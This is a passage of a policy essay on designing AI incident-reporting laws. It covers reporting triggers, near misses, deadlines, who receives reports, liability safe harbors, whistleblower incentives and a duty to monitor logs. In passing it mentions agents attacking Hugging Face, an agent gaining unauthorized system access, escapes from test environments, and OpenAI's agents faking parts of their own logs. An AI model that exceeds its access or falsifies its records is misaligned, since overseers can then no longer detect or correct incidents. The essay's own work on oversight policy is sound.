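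### Which events to report

Proposals for AI reporting disagree most about what should trigger a report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and adding to it as officials learn to handle the reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favors restraint, arguing that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms.

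Arnold and Llerena think the current triggers are far too narrow, since officials would hear about mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They also suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or hacking abilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems has a similar gap. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the duty depends on harm, so a company need not report that an attacker has taken over its agent unless harm follows.

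Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "narrow". Gailmard and colleagues worry mainly about officials receiving more reports than they can use, while Arnold and Llerena object to requiring reports only after harm occurs. A trigger can avoid both problems if it describes a rare, easily recognized event, such as an AI agent gaining access to a computer system without permission. That would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the payroll incident without requiring a lawyer to decide whether the agent had deceived anyone.

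A fixed list will miss new kinds of failure, which may be the ones officials most need to hear about. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency revise the list within limits the legislature sets. Gailmard and colleagues suggest scheduled reviews and expiry dates. Otherwise, the legislature has to amend the law itself, as California's has done several times to add types of sensitive data to its breach law.

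Companies also exploit gaps in a list. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Vague wording has similar effects. When it was unclear which safety-defect documents American carmakers had to give NHTSA, some denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed.

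### Near misses

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the same were true of AI, an industry with 20 harmful events a year would have up to 6,000 near misses. Most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary, and safety researchers generally agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reports of listed incidents, voluntary reports of others, and a channel for the public to report incidents. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind of reporting misses too much by itself. For example, hospitals that could choose whether to report left out many incidents.

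Voluntary programs can also fail to attract many companies. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation program and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may behave more like railroads than like pilots. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages developers from sharing information and that AI employees rarely have unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programs.

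Reporting should therefore probably be compulsory for the most serious near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. Companies could report the rest as totals. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymize incidents. For example, a quarterly report showing that blocked attempts to open forbidden files had risen from 900 to 4,200 would be more useful to officials than 4,200 separate forms.

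### Deadlines

A company in the middle of an incident may not know what happened, and the engineers who could explain it are busy stopping it. Wei and Heim would let companies send a brief notice first and a full report later, as would Arnold and Llerena. The EU's AI Act already permits an incomplete first report on high-risk systems. US federal agencies must report cyber incidents within an hour but can leave the analysis of causes until the end.

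Arnold and Llerena would reserve fast deadlines for a small group of severe incidents. They think even an event like the Hugging Face attack may allow more time. The extra time seems right for the explanation but not for the first notice, because Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it. If OpenAI had already traced the attack to its own models, a one-paragraph notice within 72 hours would have taken it little effort and could have reached Hugging Face sooner.

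An early notice should not count as an admission. Otherwise lawyers will spend the first three days deciding whether the event has to be reported. The law also has to define when the reporting period starts. If it starts when any employee learns the basic facts, a company can't gain time by passing the news slowly to its legal department.

### Who receives the reports

Companies may speak more freely to an agency that can't punish them, which is why NASA receives pilots' reports. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. But an agency without enforcement powers can do little about a company that reports a dangerous practice and then continues it. In Kesari's study, a duty to report breaches to state attorneys general, who can sue, reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

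A regulator could receive compulsory reports while a technical body collects voluntary ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a voluntary, anonymized database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. Dixon and Frase would add an independent board to investigate the causes of major incidents, as an existing board does for American plane crashes.

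It is less clear whether AI needs its own reporting system. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports through existing agencies where possible, so the Food and Drug Administration would receive reports of faulty medical devices that use AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends sharing reports with agencies that know the field. The two papers aren't independent, because Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho worked on both. Dixon and Frase worry that separate agencies would collect data that nobody can compare, so they want one federal framework with minimum standards for everyone.

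Without coordination, AI reporting rules could multiply as they have in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. One way to reconcile the proposals for AI reporting is to copy the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the right agency. An AI company could file one standard form, and the receiving office would decide who else needed it.

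That office needs people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Arnold and Llerena fear that reports will stay in a state office with little authority. They want states to share important reports with allies and with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

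### Who else can read them

Secrecy makes revealing an incident less damaging to an organization, but it also keeps the report from people who could use it. All 11 American reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues examined allow some public access to their data. Outside researchers have used the drug database to find side effects and interactions that regulators had missed. Arnold and Llerena write that outside experts were invaluable in analyzing the Hugging Face attack.

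Removing a company's name may not hide its identity when only a few companies train frontier models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests publishing broad categories instead of narratives, with enough reports in each category that none stands out. It also warns that a competitor that had filed several reports could subtract them from the published totals and infer details of another company's incident.

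Categories alone would be a poor basis for enforcement. Cruise could have ticked "pedestrian injured" on a form without mentioning that its car had dragged her. Even if the public sees only totals, regulators therefore need the narrative and the logs, and anyone whose systems or data an agent accessed needs to be told, because they may need to change passwords. Telling them makes it harder for the company to leave the incident out of its report.

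### How much of the cost the law can remove

The last row of the table assumed that the law could spare a reporter 55% of the cost of revealing an incident. One possible breakdown of the $2 million shows why it may be hard to spare more:

| Cost of revealing the incident | Amount | Can the law remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government fines for the incident | $600,000 | Yes |
| Damages and legal fees | $500,000 | Yes, if the legislature limits lawsuits |
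| Lost customers | $750,000 | No |
| Staff time | $150,000 | Very little |

Fines and lawsuits add up to $1.1 million, or 55% of the total. No law can make a clinic keep a supplier it no longer trusts. Secrecy might keep some of these clinics as customers, but it would harm them if the incident put their own data at risk. Even if the law protected companies that report from every fine and lawsuit, the detection probability in this example would still need to be 30%.

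The main objection to such protection is that negligent companies would escape liability. Suppose a secure test environment costs $500,000, and a developer without one has a 50% chance of an incident. If every incident became known and cost the full $2 million, going without the environment would cost $1 million on average, so the developer would pay for it. If a report canceled all fines and lawsuits, going without it would cost $450,000 on average. The developer would then take the risk, and anyone harmed by an incident would go uncompensated.

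But many incidents never become public. With the original 10% detection probability and $1 million penalty, the developer would stay silent, and skipping the precaution would cost it $150,000 on average. A negligent company that nobody catches already escapes liability, and in this case it would pay more under rules that led it to report. The objection is therefore strongest for incidents with obvious victims and weakest for near misses inside a laboratory. Aviation programs similarly protect reports of mistakes but not of accidents.

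The usual answer to the objection is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A regulator or plaintiff can't use the report as evidence, but can still bring a case based on logs, witnesses or the victim's records. Germany applies this rule to breach notices when it seeks to fine the company that sent them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

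This compromise removes less of the cost. If regulators and plaintiffs could prove half of their claims without the report, the company would save only $550,000 of the $1.1 million. The detection probability would then have to be about 48% instead of 30%. The law's protection also has to cover only the report itself, because otherwise a company could attach its most damaging existing documents and claim that they had become secret too.

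Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbor from punitive enforcement for organizations that report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. This exception protects the public, but a company can rely less on the safe harbor because it may not know in advance whether a court will call its conduct willful. In the American drug-safety systems that Gailmard and colleagues reviewed, the liability shields cover doctors who report voluntarily but not manufacturers, which must report. A safe harbor for compulsory reports would therefore give AI developers more protection than drug manufacturers get.

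### The penalty and the problem of needless reports

Partial protection also makes a moderate penalty more useful. If the law protects only the report and the detection probability is 30%, a penalty of about $2.8 million is enough in the example, just below the $3 million maximum for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. Wei and Heim think penalties for failing to report may be effective in compulsory systems, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of poor compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

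The workplace and car cases suggest that a company that misses the deadline but then reports voluntarily should face a much smaller penalty than one that an inspector catches, and that a false report should carry a larger penalty than a missing one.

Protecting those who report can also produce needless reports. Pilots, for example, file reports with NASA to protect themselves from a suspension. Suppose a trivial event has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning out to be serious and a 10% chance of coming to light, and a report would protect the company from $1.1 million in fines and lawsuits. A report then saves $110 on average. If software can prepare it for $5, the company saves money on average by reporting every trivial event it finds.

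A fee for each report would discourage this, but it would also discourage reports of near misses. Officials could instead offer protection only for events on the list and accept the rest as quarterly totals. They could also tell companies which reports had been useful, something American banks rarely learn. For reports from the public, Wei and Heim describe systems in which local or industry bodies keep routine cases and pass on only those with wider lessons.

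### Auditors, victims and whistleblowers

Raising the detection probability from 10% to 30% requires sources of information that the company doesn't control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

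Auditors could sample a company's logs and check whether it had reported the incidents in them, much as Massachusetts compared amputations with employers' reports. They would need the original logs, since a company could leave the worst incidents out of a summary. Independent researchers can also find faults, but many developers' terms of service prohibit the necessary tests. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates requested a safe harbor that would protect people who test a model, but not the company that made it. Bommasani and colleagues also support this safe harbor.

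People who have a problem with a product usually complain to the business that sold it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The company that sells an AI service may therefore hear about a failure that neither the model's developer nor the regulator knows about. Requiring the seller to pass serious complaints on to both would help them learn of such failures.

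Employees are probably the best source for incidents with no outside victim. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half first raised the problem inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually took it outside.

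Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, letting them report anonymously and rewarding them. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting sanction, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the sanctions are large. Thirty percent of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, which may not persuade a highly paid engineer to risk a career. Beri and Baker would keep the reward below the full sanction so that an employee and a company can't profit by arranging a violation.

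The sample can't show how well any of these measures work. Beri and Baker drew it from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so it leaves out employees who stayed silent or were ignored. Financial rewards seem to have motivated 27% of the whistleblowers, but few could have received one from the government. The better evidence for rewards comes from experiments. A review that Beri and Baker cite found that rewards increased reporting in experiments, though the results are mixed on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for speaking up.

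Even if each employee is unlikely to report an incident, the chance that someone will can be substantial. If ten people know about an incident and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The figure may be lower in practice because colleagues often fear the same manager, so their decisions aren't independent. A company might respond by telling fewer people about incidents. If only three people know, the chance falls to about 14%, but the company has fewer engineers to fix the problem.

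Whistleblowers need clear triggers as much as companies do. An engineer who doesn't know whether an incident was reportable can't be sure the company broke the law by staying silent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risks even when no law was broken, and ask whether to cover contractors. Beri and Baker propose an advice service to help employees judge whether they have reasonable cause to report. The office that receives tips would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and its program had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through tens of thousands a year.

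### A minimum duty to monitor

Protecting companies that report and detecting more incidents can make reporting a known incident cheaper than hiding it, but never learning about the incident may be cheaper still. If a detected incident costs a company $2 million, the chance of detection is 30%, and reporting spares the company 55% of the cost, then reporting costs $900,000. A company that never looked has a 30% chance of paying the full $2 million but faces no penalty for failing to report, so it pays $600,000 on average.

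A minimum duty to monitor closes this gap if breaking it carries the same $1 million penalty as hiding an incident. The company that never looked then faces a 30% chance of paying $3 million, or $900,000 on average, so not looking no longer gives it an advantage. The incentive to monitor may be stronger in practice, because an inspector can discover that a company keeps no logs without first finding an incident. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that a company has a reason to do fewer or less careful risk assessments if it has to report what they find but the law sets no minimum standard for them.

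Deciding what counts as monitoring is the difficult part. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to keep logs and companies to retain them for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the Act doesn't specify how to record an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents. Six months may also be too short if an attacker alters an agent's memory gradually.

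A duty to store logs would also have to require reviews and alerts, since storing logs isn't enough if nobody reads them. Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automatic recorders, like those on aircraft, that could save a snapshot of the model and its surroundings when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs, so agents must not be able to edit these records. Because the recorders would also capture trade secrets and customers' data, a regulator could leave the full record with the company, forbid it to delete the record, and ask for the relevant part after an incident.

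Small companies would find this expensive, so the requirements should depend on what an agent can do. One that can move money or change medical records needs closer monitoring than one that suggests recipes.

### Triggers for reporting the use of AI

For ordinary uses of AI, such as in hiring, a rule can require disclosure whenever an organization uses a certain kind of tool, or only when the tool influences a decision enough. New York City takes the second approach, which spares employers from reporting software that hardly matters but also lets them avoid the requirement by describing the software's role differently. Regulators can check whether an employer bought a program much more easily than they can check how much a recruiter relied on its score.

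A trigger based on presence has the opposite weakness. Suppose an employer uses three AI programs, one to schedule interviews, one to summarize résumés and one to rank applicants. The employer has to disclose all three, and an applicant can't tell which one matters. As AI becomes part of most office software, nearly every employer would give the same notice. Admitting to AI use would then carry little stigma, but applicants would learn little from the notice.

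A third option is to base the trigger on what the software does. The rule could cover any program that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The scheduling program would be exempt, while the ranking program would be covered even if recruiters claimed to ignore it. The program that summarizes résumés would remain a borderline case, because it doesn't rank anyone but recruiters may reject an applicant over something it left out. Lawmakers would have to name such programs or accept that the rule won't cover some influential tools.

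| Program | Trigger based on presence | Trigger based on influence | Trigger based on function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | Report | No report | No report |
| Summarizes résumés | Report | Depends on how recruiters use it | Depends on the wording |
| Ranks applicants | Report | Depends on the weight of the score | Report |

Software vendors could supply the independent check that New York City lacks. Most reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database of drug and device problems come from manufacturers, not from patients or doctors. If vendors of ranking software also had to report to the city, by giving it a confidential list of their customers, officials could check which of those customers had published audits. The list would miss employers that built their own tools and might include some that bought a tool but don't use it. But the city would know which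 employers to ask without waiting for complaints.
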